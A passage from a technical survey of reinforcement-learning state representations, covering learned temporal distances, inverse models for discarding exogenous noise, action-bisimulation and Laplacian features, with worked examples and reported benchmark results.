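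An infinite distance does not mean that anyone cares about the change. If the agent can permanently scratch the underside of the vase, the distance from the scratched state back to the unscratched one is also infinite. The side-effect penalties discussed in a later section have the same problem.

### Learning distances from experience

In a small environment with known transitions, a shortest-path algorithm can compute every minimum action distance. An agent that can't list its states has to learn a function that estimates the distance between any two of them.

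Overestimating the temporal distance between two states loosens the bound on value but keeps it true, while underestimating it may lead the agent to count on a path that doesn't exist.

A quasimetric network satisfies the triangle inequality by design. It encodes each state as a vector and computes the distance from one state to another with a formula, such as the largest amount by which any number in the first vector exceeds its counterpart in the second. If the vectors for the intact and broken vase are (1, 0) and (0, 50), the distance from intact to broken is 1 and the distance back is 50.

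Wang and colleagues train such a network by constrained optimisation, pushing randomly chosen states as far apart as possible while keeping each observed step no longer than its actual cost. They compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains, where the objects can move apart only until the shortest chain is taut. In the corridor, each step can be at most 1 long, so by the triangle inequality the distance from state 1 to state 5 can be at most 4, and the maximisation stretches it to exactly 4. Wang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal distances if the network can represent every quasimetric and the data cover all the transitions.

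One experiment tested the method on an underpowered car that has to climb a hill. It divided the car's positions and speeds into a 160 × 160 grid so that the true distances could be computed. The method accurately recovered the pattern of these distances from random driving data. The same training with a symmetric distance did not, because the car rolls downhill more easily than it climbs, so the distance between two states depends on the direction of travel.

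The method assumes deterministic transitions. If outcomes are random, the constraints treat every observed outcome as one the agent could have chosen. The solution is then the minimum action distance, as Steccanella and colleagues prove for essentially the same optimisation problem. For the trip with a dead end, this distance would be 1 step instead of 2, an unsafe underestimate.

Later papers vary the constraints. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the equations of motion in continuous time. If the agent can move at unit speed in every direction, the distance to the goal must increase at a rate of 1 as the agent moves directly away from the goal. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) still assumes deterministic transitions. *NFTR* (2026) relies on the triangle inequality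 alone. It uses a learned distance to measure how much a waypoint lengthens the route, even if the distance is inaccurate.

Steccanella and colleagues instead use the number of steps between states on a recorded trajectory. If the agent got from one state to another in 12 steps, the distance can't exceed 12. Their method, MadDist, fits distances to these counts, penalises estimates that exceed them, and pushes random pairs of states apart. It doesn't need rewards or a record of the actions.

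To test the distances separately from policy learning, they gave each method the same simple planner and a perfect simulator. The planner tries random action sequences and keeps the one that brings the agent closest to the goal according to the learned distance. In six point-maze tests, MadDist reached the goal in 93% to 100% of trials, and the method of Wang and colleagues in 81% to 97%. A 2024 method by Park, Kreiman and Levine, which represents temporal distance as straight-line distance between codes, reached it in 5% to 67%. With a four-legged robot and purely random training data, the three methods succeeded in 80%, 49% and 1% of trials, respectively.

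Straight-line distance is symmetric, so it can't represent the vase, and it can't always match step counts even when every step is reversible. In a ring of four states, each state is one step from its two neighbours and two steps from the state opposite. If opposite states A and C are placed 2 apart, the other two must both lie at the midpoint to be 1 from each, so the distance between them is 0 instead of 2.

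*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces* (Reichlin, Vasco et al., 2024) preserves only the order of distances. If one state is closer than another to a goal, its code must also be closer to the goal's code. Placing the four states at the corners of a square achieves this, since the diagonal is longer than the sides. The paper proves that when this order is preserved and transitions are deterministic, an agent that always moves to the state whose code is closest to the goal's takes an optimal path. The distances themselves are wrong, so the method preserves the optimal choices for reaching a single goal but not the value bound.

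### Learning distances from random outcomes

Contrastive learning can estimate the discounted successor distance from recorded trajectories. A network learns to give high scores to pairs of states from the same trajectory and low scores to random pairs. With enough data, its score for s and g approaches the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to visit g after s than in general. The distance is the score for g paired with itself minus the score for s and g, since the subtraction removes the part that depends only on how common g is. Myers and colleagues fit the result with a quasimetric network.

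These distances describe the policy that collected the data. A poor policy takes more steps between states than the best one, so apart from estimation errors, the distances can be too long but not too short. The triangle inequality shortens some of them by joining pieces of different trajectories. In a two-dimensional navigation task that required such joins, the method reached about 80% of goals, versus about 50% for the best earlier method. In the largest of its simulated mazes for a four-legged robot, the better of its two variants succeeded in 74.5% of trials with varied training data, versus 51.5% for the method of Wang and colleagues.

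Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, extend this to the best policy with a method called temporal metric distillation. It measures distances from a state s and also from the pair (s, a), meaning state s after the agent has chosen action a. Two further constraints apply:

- The distance from s to (s, a) is zero, because merely choosing an action takes no time.
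- For each pair (s, a), e^(−d) is γ times the average of e^(−d) over the possible next states.

By the triangle inequality, the first constraint makes the distance from s to a goal no longer than the distance via any action, including the best one. The second averages over random outcomes, so the agent doesn't assume it can choose a lucky one. With both constraints, the distance converges to the optimal discounted successor distance if the data cover every state and action.

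The paper tests this on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated agents learn from fixed datasets and then have to reach new goals. Some datasets contain only short trajectories, which the agent has to combine into longer ones, and some mazes have teleporters with random outcomes. In a teleporter maze with exploratory data, temporal metric distillation reached 49.6% of goals, contrastive learning without a quasimetric reached 19.5%, and the method of Wang and colleagues reached 2.3%. But in another teleporter maze, a method with no quasimetric structure reached 44.4% and temporal metric distillation reached 29.3%, so performance evidently depends on more than handling randomness correctly.

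When a goal is many steps away, learning from one step at a time can be too slow. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compares each state with waypoints various numbers of steps ahead on the same trajectory. In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, this method succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 0% when using single steps. Across 95 OGBench tasks, including a new maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross, it averaged 36.3%, about twice the 18.7% of the next-best method. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than that of temporal metric distillation. In small environments with full data, the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, but not necessarily optimal.

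### Describing a goal by its distances

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) use temporal distances to describe goals to an agent. The dual goal representation of a goal g is the list of distances to g from every state. In the corridor, the representation of state 3 is (2, 1, 0, 1, 2), and that of state 5 is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0).

The largest difference between corresponding entries in two such lists equals the temporal distance between their goals. By the triangle inequality, corresponding entries can't differ by more than the longer of the two trips between the goals, and the entries for one of the goals differ by exactly that much. For states 3 and 5, the largest difference is 2. The reachability bound therefore applies directly to these representations.

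Park and colleagues prove that the representation contains enough information to choose optimal actions for reaching any goal. They also prove that it ignores noise, in the sense that two observations of the same underlying state have the same representation. This is consistent with the rule that temporal distance never merges distinct states, because the second theorem defines reaching a goal as reaching the right underlying state, whatever the agent observes there. In the corridor with a lamp that the agent can't control, state 3 is then the same goal whether the lamp is on or off, so the theorem implicitly assumes that no reward depends on the lamp.

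In practice, Park and colleagues train a network to predict the distances and represent the goal by the network's encoding of it. They tested this representation on 20 OGBench tasks. On the 13 where the agent observes positions and angles directly, it had an average success rate of 41% with one standard learning algorithm, compared with 34% for unprocessed goals and 35% for the best earlier representation. With camera images, it was best or tied for best on five of seven tasks. It failed completely on the other two, both visual puzzles, where unprocessed goals had success rates of 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to processing the images of the goal and the current state separately.

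Accurate distances may not explain the gains. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned distances with exact ones from a shortest-path search. Across nine comparisons in mazes, the exact distances helped in two, hurt in one and made no clear difference in six. The paper then added so much noise to the long distances that far-off goals tended to appear in reverse order. Success fell by only about five or six percentage points, which was within the margin of error. By contrast, adding a richer encoding of the agent's own position raised success in one maze from 32% to 84%.

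These results don't conflict with those of Steccanella and colleagues, whose planner chose actions using the learned distance and so depended on its accuracy. Here the distances were only one input to a network that learned its own policy. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the distances are accurate, which a value guarantee requires.

### Paths the agent does not take

The reachability bound holds for optimal values because an optimal agent would take the path between the two states if it were worthwhile. An agent following a fixed policy may never take that path, so the bound can fail for the policy's values. States 4 and 5 of the corridor are one step apart in each direction, so their optimal values differ by at most 1. But under the earlier policy, which goes right in state 5 and left everywhere else, their values are 0 and 10 with the usual reward in state 5.

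We can repair the guarantee by measuring travel times under the policy itself. For non-negative rewards,

V^π(s) ≥ E_π[γᵀ] V^π(s′),

where T is now the time that π takes to get from s to s′. In the example, π never gets from 4 to 5, so the bound is zero. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) proves a similar result for average reward. Under a fixed policy, biases differ by at most twice the range of rewards times a diameter that uses that policy's own travel times.

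An agent that tries to take the path but can't carry it out has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm that had to move up to four objects in sequence. The arm succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. The next best method succeeded in 9, 6, 1 and 0.

Suppose a robot has one chance to put four objects back on a table, and succeeds with probability q after k steps. If failure is worth nothing, the disturbed table is worth qγᵏ times as much to this robot as the restored one. If the robot succeeds 2 times in 15, this factor is at most about 13%, even without discounting. For an optimal agent that never drops anything, the factor is γᵏ, which is close to 1 if the agent discounts little over those k steps. A temporal distance that assumes optimal behaviour would therefore make the change look almost harmless,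 although this robot would usually fail to undo it.

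## Action-based invariance: comparing states by what the agent can change

The successor distance and temporal distance both separate any two distinct states, even two camera images that differ only in the clouds outside a window. An agent can ignore the clouds if it records only what its own actions affect. The usual way to identify what they affect is to train an inverse model, which predicts the action from the states before and after it, and to keep only the information that improves the prediction.

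### Single-step inverse models

Suppose again that the corridor has a lamp that switches on and off by itself, and that the agent collects data by moving at random. Let s be the agent's position and e the state of the lamp. Since the two change independently, a step from (s, e) to (s′, e′) after action a has probability T(s′ | s, a) · T_e(e′ | e). If the agent picks action a with probability π(a), Bayes' rule gives the probability that it took a:

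P(a | s, e, s′, e′) = T(s′ | s, a) T_e(e′ | e) π(a) / Σ T(s′ | s, b) T_e(e′ | e) π(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The factor for the lamp appears in every term, so it cancels. The lamp doesn't help to predict the action, and an encoder that keeps as little information as possible will drop it. The same is true of a background video, however complicated, as long as the video and the agent don't affect each other. The cancellation also requires that the agent's choices don't depend on the lamp. Otherwise π(a) would vary with e, and the lamp could be a clue to the action.

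In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) tested this on images of coloured dots. They trained an encoder together with a forward model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and an inverse model, meant to prevent collapse. When the agent controlled one dot and a second dot moved at random, the codes varied in only two directions, enough to represent the first dot's position. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not turn it. A decoder trained to redraw the images from the codes produced a blob, averaged over all orientations. When the agent could also turn the triangle, the decoder drew it sharply.

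When used for planning, the same encoder reached 84% of goals in a simulated task with a robot gripper and a cube, compared with 59% for a method that prevents collapse by forcing the codes into a Gaussian distribution. On three simpler tasks the two methods were about equal. However, the inverse model was worse at recording things that the agent moves only indirectly. In a task where the agent pushes a block, a linear readout of the codes explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, versus 93% for the other method. For the agent's own position, the figures were 99% and 95%. This is probably because the agent's own movement usually reveals the action, so the block adds little information about it.

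A single step can also be too short to show where the agent is. In the corridor, three labels are enough to identify every action, although there are five states. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) observed the same problem with a real robot arm in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. The arm moved between nine positions on a 3 × 3 grid, and a single-step encoder merged the three positions in the middle row.

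### Predicting actions from further ahead

Lamb and colleagues aim to recover everything the agent controls and nothing else. Their model of the environment, the exogenous block MDP, splits each state into two parts. The endogenous part s changes according to the agent's actions, and the exogenous part e changes by itself:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_e(e′ | e).

The agent receives an observation, such as an image, instead of seeing either part directly. Each possible observation comes from only one pair (s, e), so in principle the agent can work out both parts from it. The endogenous part includes anything that limits the agent, such as an obstacle in the arm's way, even if the agent can't move it. The exogenous part includes only things that never interact with the agent.

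The method trains a multi-step inverse model to predict the first action the agent took between two observations k steps apart, given k and the codes of both observations. The training data cover all values of k up to some horizon. Among the encoders that allow the best possible prediction, the method uses one with the fewest distinct codes.

The argument that this recovers the endogenous state has two parts. First, the cancellation above also works over k steps if the agent's choices never depend on e, so the best prediction needs only the endogenous states. Second, merging any two endogenous states makes the prediction worse. For example, the three-label code merges states 1 and 4 of the corridor. If the agent starts in state 2 and takes two steps, it ends in state 1 only by going left twice (the second time into the wall), and in state 4 only by going right twice. An inverse model that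 receives the same code for 1 and 4 can't determine whether the first action was left or right.

Lamb and colleagues' robot arm experiment used about 14,000 images, taken while the arm moved at random in front of a television, flashing lights and bobbing toy birds. A second network predicted the arm's true position with 99.8% accuracy from the multi-step codes, 86.8% from single-step codes and 20.8% from codes trained to reconstruct the image. In another test, each of nine mazes contained its own agent. An encoder trained on one agent's actions recovered that agent's position almost perfectly and discarded information about the other eight.

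The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many endogenous states, that they change deterministically and that the data cover them all. It also assumes that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other in at most D steps. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption excludes irreversible changes, such as permanent damage to the robot. The theorem therefore does not cover the earlier vase example, even though the agent fully controls whether the vase breaks.

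### Loops and clocks

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies two gaps in the proof. The proof assumes, without justification, that for any two endogenous states, the agent can reach both from some common starting state in the same number of steps, and that this number is at most D.

The required number of steps can be larger than D. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between two loops at a junction. The long loop passes through states u₁ and u₂ before returning to the junction, and the short loop passes through a single state v. No two states are more than three steps apart, so D = 3. In the first three steps from the junction, the agent can be in u₂ only after two steps and in v only after one or three. Since the inverse model is given the number of steps, it never has to distinguish u₂ from v, and the encoder merges them. Four is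 the smallest number of steps after which the agent could be in either state.

Merging u₂ and v can make an agent plan badly. Suppose u₂ has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. An agent that assigns the same reward to u₂ and v will prefer the short loop, because that loop reaches the merged state more often, and will never receive any reward.

Levine and colleagues prove that a horizon of 2D² + D is always long enough if the two states can ever be reached in the same number of steps. They also construct cases that need a horizon of roughly D²/2, but the corridor is not one of them. They find that a horizon of D should be enough if the agent can stay put in even one state, as it can at the corridor's walls.

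The second gap concerns periodic environments, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps. Suppose both loops at the junction take three steps, one through u₁ and u₂ and the other through v₁ and v₂. The agent can reach u₁ one step after leaving the junction and u₂ two steps after, but from any given starting state it can never reach both at the same horizon. The encoder therefore merges u₁ with u₂, and v₁ with v₂.

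Adding a forward model that predicts the next code fixes this. If the encoder gives u₁ and u₂ the same code, the next code is sometimes that same code and sometimes the junction's, so the forward model fails until the encoder separates them. The paper tested this on nine mazes like those of Lamb and colleagues, altered to make movement periodic. The original method learned a usable encoding in 1 of 20 training runs, compared with 19 of 20 for the version with the forward model. Both succeeded every time on the ordinary mazes. Levine and colleagues call the failures edge cases, but they also found that the forward model reduced the amount of data needed in small simulated environments.

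Even the repaired method can merge states whose differences matter for reward. Lamb and colleagues show why single-step models fail with a ring of six states, in which the agent must move one place forward or back at every step. If opposite states (1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6) share a code, each move can still be inferred from the codes. But if the agent moves at random, multi-step models have the same problem. Every move switches the agent between odd- and even-numbered states, so the number of steps determines whether the start and end states are both odd or both even. Together with the codes, this determines how far round the ring the end state is from the start. A forward model does not separate opposite states either, because moving forward from 1 or 4 leads to 2 or 5, which share a code.

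In the model, whether the agent is on an odd or even state is exogenous, because it alternates at every step whatever the agent does. The merged encoding therefore counts as correct under Levine and colleagues' theorem. But the agent can still visit state 1, and if only that state has a reward, the best move is back from state 2 and forward from state 5. The encoding doesn't distinguish states 2 and 5.

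### Action-bisimulation

Rudolph and colleagues keep the single-step inverse model and look further ahead by recursion. Their metric, action-bisimulation, is

d(s, s′) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(s) − ψ(s′)‖ + c · average over a of W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)).

Here ψ is the single-step code, ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute differences between the entries of two codes, and W is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the ground distance. The average weights all actions equally. The constant c, between 0 and 1, acts as a discount factor, so a larger c makes the metric depend more on distant consequences.

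In the corridor, states 1 and 4 may have the same single-step code, but going left from them leads to states 1 and 3 respectively, whose codes differ. The recursion therefore puts 1 and 4 at a positive distance. Unlike a multi-step inverse model, it doesn't require choosing a number of steps. It still puts opposite states of the six-state ring at distance zero if their single-step codes are equal, because each action again leads to states with equal codes.

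The agent learns the metric from images as follows:

1. It acts at random and records the transitions.
2. It trains ψ and an inverse model on these transitions, with a penalty on the size of the codes so that they contain little else.
3. It starts a second encoder, φ, and trains a forward model to predict the next φ-code from the current one and the action.
4. It draws pairs of states and computes their distance from the formula, using the forward model's predictions in place of the true next-state distributions and a slowly updated copy of φ in place of φ itself. It then adjusts φ so that the distance between the two φ-codes matches the result.
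5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until φ settles.

The recursion has a unique solution, and the encoding ignores features unconnected with the agent's actions, but neither result bounds the difference in value between two states.

Rudolph and colleagues tested the encoder in three settings, with five training runs each. In the first, an agent on a 15 × 15 grid had to reach the centre past 20 randomly placed obstacles. Pointmaze is a similar task with continuous motion, which they also ran with video clips playing in the background. In Habitat, a photorealistic simulator, the agent navigated through scans of real buildings. The encoders trained on between 100,000 and a million random steps, and then a standard algorithm learned the task starting from each encoder. The final scores were:

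| Encoder | Grid | Pointmaze | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-bisimulation | −14.3 | −30.8 | 0.775 |
| Single-step inverse model | −12.6 | −29.7 | 0.772 |
| Multi-step inverse model | −49.4 | −127.9 | 0.737 |
| Trained to reconstruct images | −13.9 | −128.4 | 0.138 |
| No pre-training | −14.5 | −128.4 | 0.728 |

Higher scores are better. Episodes last 50 steps on the grid and 128 in Pointmaze, so scores near −50 and −128 mean the agent hardly ever reached the goal.

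By the end of training, action-bisimulation was no better than the single-step model, but it needed less experience to reach a good score. This advantage was much larger with background videos, which barely affected action-bisimulation but slowed the single-step model considerably. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the single-step encoder had learned to ignore most obstacles. When they added an obstacle to the grid, the single-step code changed only if the obstacle was next to the agent, while the action-bisimulation code also changed for obstacles further away.

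The multi-step model's poor scores seem to conflict with Lamb and colleagues' results. Rudolph and colleagues argue that after several random moves, the agent's position contains little information about the first move. Lamb and colleagues also collected data from random moves, but their environments were much smaller. The arm had nine positions, and the largest maze they report had 68 states. On Rudolph and colleagues' grid, the obstacles were in new places in every episode, so there were enormously many possible states.

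None of these tasks shows whether the encoding contains enough to determine value. The goal was always in the centre of the image, so the encoding didn't have to record it. The encoder also kept learning from reward, so it could learn anything else it had missed.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent cannot change

Rakelly and colleagues tested inverse models directly against reward, starting with a small example. In state s₀, action a₀ leads to a reward and a₁ does not. In state s₁, a₁ leads to a reward and a₀ does not. Each next state can follow only one of the two actions, so an inverse model can identify the action even if s₀ and s₁ have the same representation. But an agent that relies on this representation has to act the same way in both states, so its return is 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0.

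One might try to prevent this by also requiring the code to predict the current reward. It doesn't work here, because s₀ and s₁ have the same reward. They differ only in which action leads to a reward at the next step. (Forward information, which the earlier section on transitions described, does rule out this merger.)

In the fruit-catching game described earlier, the agent's moves don't affect the fruit, and the fruit doesn't affect the agent's paddle. Rakelly and colleagues trained an inverse encoder on 64 × 64-pixel images from random play, froze it, and let an agent learn the game from its codes. Over five runs, the agent learned more slowly than one with forward information and ended with a lower return. A second network trained to locate the fruit from the codes made large errors. Adding ten coloured circles to the background of each image widened the gap in performance.

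In a further test, they trained the agent's Q-values to match nearly optimal ones instead of learning them from reward. The average error in the Q-values was about the same with the inverse encoder as with forward information, but the inverse encoder still led to a worse policy. They suspect that small errors in a few important states changed the agent's behaviour. A low average error in value is therefore weak evidence that an encoding supports good choices.

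Rakelly and colleagues compare the fruit to a traffic light, which a driver can't change but must obey. Suppose an agent is waiting in a car at a junction. The reward is 1 for crossing on green, −10 for crossing on red, and 0 for waiting. The light changes colour with probability 0.1 at each step, and γ = 0.9. An agent that can see the light crosses on green, for a value of 1, and waits on red, for a value of about 0.47. If the agent's encoding omits the light, red and green are equally likely given what it encodes, so crossing has an average reward of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, and the best policy is to wait forever. If the penalty for crossing on red were only 0.5, the best policy would be to cross immediately, which would mean running a red light half the time.

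The problem remains even if the penalty isn't attached to an action. If the car were instead penalised for being in the junction on red one step later, the current colour would still matter, because a light that is red now will be red at the next step with probability 0.9.

A careful driver's actions depend on the light, but training on them instead of random actions usually won't make the light a useful clue for a single-step model, because the car's movement already reveals whether the driver went or waited. Rakelly and colleagues repeated the fruit experiment with data from an optimal player, whose moves depend on the fruit, and the inverse encoder could still fail to encode it. The light is more useful to a multi-step model, which has to infer the first action from a position several steps later. But using such data breaks the assumption behind Lamb and colleagues' guarantee, and the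 encoder may also pick up irrelevant things that influence the driver.

The light is exogenous only if it never affects what the car can do. If crossing on red led to a crash that disabled the car, the light would be part of the endogenous state by Lamb and colleagues' definition. Their theorem would still not cover this case, because it requires endogenous states to change deterministically and the light changes at random.

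### Losing values without losing choices

An encoding can also omit something that matters a great deal without making the agent choose worse. Suppose that the reward includes the welfare of another being, which the agent can observe but can't affect. Let the total reward be f(s, a) + g(e), where f is the reward for the agent's own task and g(e) is the being's welfare. The discounted sum of future welfare is the same under every policy, so

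V*(s, e) = V_f(s) + G(e),

where V_f is the optimal value for the task alone and G(e) is the expected discounted sum of welfare from now on. Every action's Q-value contains the same G(e), so the best action never depends on e.

The values can be far apart. Suppose welfare is 1 when the being is well and 0 when it is ill, and its condition stays the same at each step with probability 0.9. At γ = 0.9, G is higher by 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.57 when the being is well. An encoding based on actions gives both conditions the same code, so no value computed from the code can reflect this difference.

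Unlike merging the rich and poor states in the earlier example, merging these states doesn't distort the agent's plans, because no action makes one condition more likely than the other. But the agent's value estimates would mislead anyone who used them to judge how well things were going. The agent's powers might also change. If it were given medicine that could cure the being, the best action would depend on the being's condition, which an encoder trained before then would not have recorded.

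Ignoring the being can also lead to worse choices even when the agent cannot influence it. If the agent should sound an alarm when the being is ill and stay silent otherwise, the reward depends on the combination of the being's condition and the action, as it does for the traffic light. In general, the agent can ignore the exogenous part without choosing worse if that part adds the same amount to the reward for every action and endogenous state.

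Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that is irrelevant to the actions in the training data but needed for later tasks, and they consider this "a feature rather than a bug". They are right about clouds outside a window but wrong about a traffic light, and an inverse model cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Rewards that depend only on the recovered state

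The guarantee holds again if reward depends only on the recovered state and the action. Lamb and colleagues point out that some optimal policy then depends only on the endogenous state. This assumption also preserves values, because observations with the same endogenous state are then bisimilar and so have the same Q-values.

Both parts of the condition are necessary. Reward must depend only on the code, and the code must contain enough information to predict the next code. A code learned by a single-step inverse model can fail the second part. Suppose the corridor's only reward is 1 in state 3, which has its own label in the three-label code. Reward then depends only on the label. States 1 and 4 share a label, but state 4 is one step from the reward and has a value of 4.74, while state 1 is two steps away and has a value of 4.26. The best action is left in state 4 and right in state 1.

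Action-bisimulation satisfies the second half for states at distance exactly zero. An average of distances is zero only if every distance is zero, so each action must lead from both states to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. If reward depends only on the action and the single-step code ψ, the two states have the same Q-values. A small positive distance does not guarantee similar optimal values, as the earlier example with 100 actions showed.

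The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. If the true reward is always within ε of some function of the endogenous state and the action, optimal values computed from that function are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the values of two states with the same code differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2. For the traffic light, where the reward for crossing is either 1 or −10, the smallest possible ε is 5.5, and the same γ gives a bound of 110, which is too large to be useful.

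The exogenous block MDP does not itself restrict reward in this way, and recent papers differ on whether to add the restriction. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives an example in which rewards are explicitly endogenous. The observations contain a string of random bits, but the reward does not depend on them, and an agent can get the maximum return by always choosing the same action. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), which uses the same model to study how agents learn actions from video, defines reward on the full state, including the exogenous part.

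In some practical problems, reward depends on both what the agent controls and what it can't influence. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a shop deciding how much stock to order. The shop can't influence demand, but its profit depends on demand as well as stock. Recording demand helps an inverse model infer the order. If orders arrive at once, the stock changes by the amount ordered minus the amount sold, so the order can't be inferred from the change in stock without information about sales. Unlike the traffic light, demand affects what the agent controls, so it is exogenous only in the looser sense that the agent doesn't influence it, not in Lamb and colleagues' sense.

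An agent that can't rely on the assumption also has to learn about the exogenous part, and this can be most of the learning. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study agents that know which parts of the state their actions don't influence. They prove that the number of exogenous states is the only state count in the leading term of the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses while learning. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

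The problem is easier when the irrelevant-looking part of each observation is fresh noise. In *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs*, Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022) study environments in which a hidden state produces a new random observation at every step. All observations from one hidden state have the same next-state distributions. If reward depends only on the observation, the agent can use one policy and one set of future values for all of them, by the exact result in the section on transitions.

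Jedra and colleagues calculate how much this reduces the experience an agent needs. Let n be the number of possible observations, and suppose the agent must come within ε of the best average reward per step for every bounded reward, including rewards that depend on the full observation. The agent needs on the order of n²/ε² steps of experience if there are no hidden states, and about n/ε² if there are. It first has to find the hidden states, which is impossible if two of them have the same outgoing transition probabilities and proportional incoming ones.

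## Guarantees that hold on average over rewards

The guarantees so far hold for every reward in some class, including the one least favourable to the metric. If we instead treat the reward as random, we can ask how much the values of two states typically differ.

### Typical differences in value

Fix a policy, and let u be the row of the successor representation M for state s minus the row for s′. The difference in value is the sum of u(x) r(x) over all states x. Suppose that rewards in different states are independent, each with mean 0 and variance σ². If we square the sum and average over rewards, every product of two different states' rewards averages to zero, which leaves

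average of (V_r(s) − V_r(s′))² = σ² Σ u(x)².

The root-mean-square difference in value is therefore σ times the Euclidean distance between the two rows. This still holds if the mean reward is not zero, as long as it is the same for every state, because the entries of u sum to zero.

If each reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, σ is 1. At γ = 0.9, the three pairs of states from the section on the successor representation, and one new pair, then compare as follows:

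| Pair | Largest difference in value | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping states | 1.053 | 0.744 |
| Identical futures | 2 | 1.414 |
| Absorbing states | 20 | 14.14 |
| Separate regions | 20 | 2.44 |

In the last row, the two states lie in separate regions of 50 states each, and at every step the agent jumps to a random state in its own region. A reward of 1 throughout one region and −1 throughout the other makes the two states' values differ by 20. A random reward gives both regions a mix of good and bad states, which mostly cancel out. By Chebyshev's inequality, the difference exceeds 12.2, five times the root-mean-square difference, for at most 4% of rewards.

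Averaging over rewards still leaves any two distinct states a positive distance apart, because M is invertible and so has no two equal rows. Like the successor distance, the formula applies only to values under a fixed policy.

### Correlated rewards

Independence is a strong assumption, since neighbouring states often have similar rewards. Let C(x, y) be the covariance between the rewards in x and y, which is positive if they tend to be high or low together. The same calculation gives

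average of (V_r(s) − V_r(s′))² = Σ u(x) C(x, y) u(y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states x and y.

For the identical empty rooms E and F, which the agent never leaves, a correlation of c between their rewards reduces the typical difference from 14.14 to 14.14 × √(1 − c). The difference is 1.41 at c = 0.99 and zero at c = 1, where merging the rooms is safe. Earlier we had to assume that the rooms had equal rewards, but with a covariance matrix we can assume instead that their rewards are correlated to some degree.

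Correlation between rewards can also increase the differences between states. If the rewards of any two states in the same region have a correlation of 0.5, the typical difference between the separate regions rises from 2.44 to about 10.1, because the rewards within a region no longer cancel out. When rewards vary smoothly, differences between whole regions matter more than differences between neighbours.

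The Dirichlet prior, which Ollivier uses to make sharp changes in reward less likely, takes its correlations from the dynamics. It penalises the average squared change in reward over one step, plus α times the average squared reward. For a random walk in the corridor with α = 1, the reward in state 1 has correlations of 0.44, 0.17, 0.07 and 0.03 with the rewards in states 2 to 5. But the rewards in E and F have zero correlation, because no step connects the two states. We expect these rewards to be equal because the rooms look the same, and this prior cannot reflect that.

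### The graph Laplacian

We can describe slow and fast variation by treating the states as points on a graph and the steps of a random walk as links. The graph Laplacian turns a function f on the states into a new function, whose value at each state is f at that state minus the average of f one step later. (If steps are likelier in one direction than the other, the usual definition averages the two directions.) An eigenfunction is a function that the Laplacian only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. An eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue has similar values at neighbouring states.

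The corridor has five eigenfunctions. One is constant, with eigenvalue 0. The slowest of the others, with eigenvalue 0.19, falls steadily from one end to the other: 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95. The fastest, with eigenvalue 1.81, alternates in sign: 0.31, −0.81, 1, −0.81, 0.31.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that if the reward is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ, its value function under the random walk is the reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ(1 − μ)). At γ = 0.9, this factor is 3.68 for the slowest-varying eigenfunction and 0.58 for the fastest, because a walking agent soon averages out rewards that alternate from cell to cell. When rewards are independent, all four non-constant eigenfunctions contribute equally to the variation in reward, but the slowest accounts for 83% of the average squared variation in value, and the slowest two for 94%. A few eigenfunctions can therefore summarise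 values well even when they summarise rewards badly.

*Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) proposes eigenfunctions of this kind as general-purpose features for approximating value functions. *Representation Policy Iteration* (2012) gives the intuition that the Laplacian and the Bellman equation both smooth functions along the graph. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this precise for rewards in a single state. Apart from a constant, proto-value functions are the best set of features of their size for approximating the value functions of all such rewards under the uniformly random policy.

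An agent sometimes needs even fewer features to choose good actions than to estimate values well. Touati and colleagues consider a ring of n states in which the agent can move either way. Two features, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle around the ring, are enough for it to reach any goal by a shortest path. These features can't represent a reward at a single state, but their closest approximation is a smooth wave that peaks there, so the agent can reach the goal by always moving to the neighboring state where the wave is higher.

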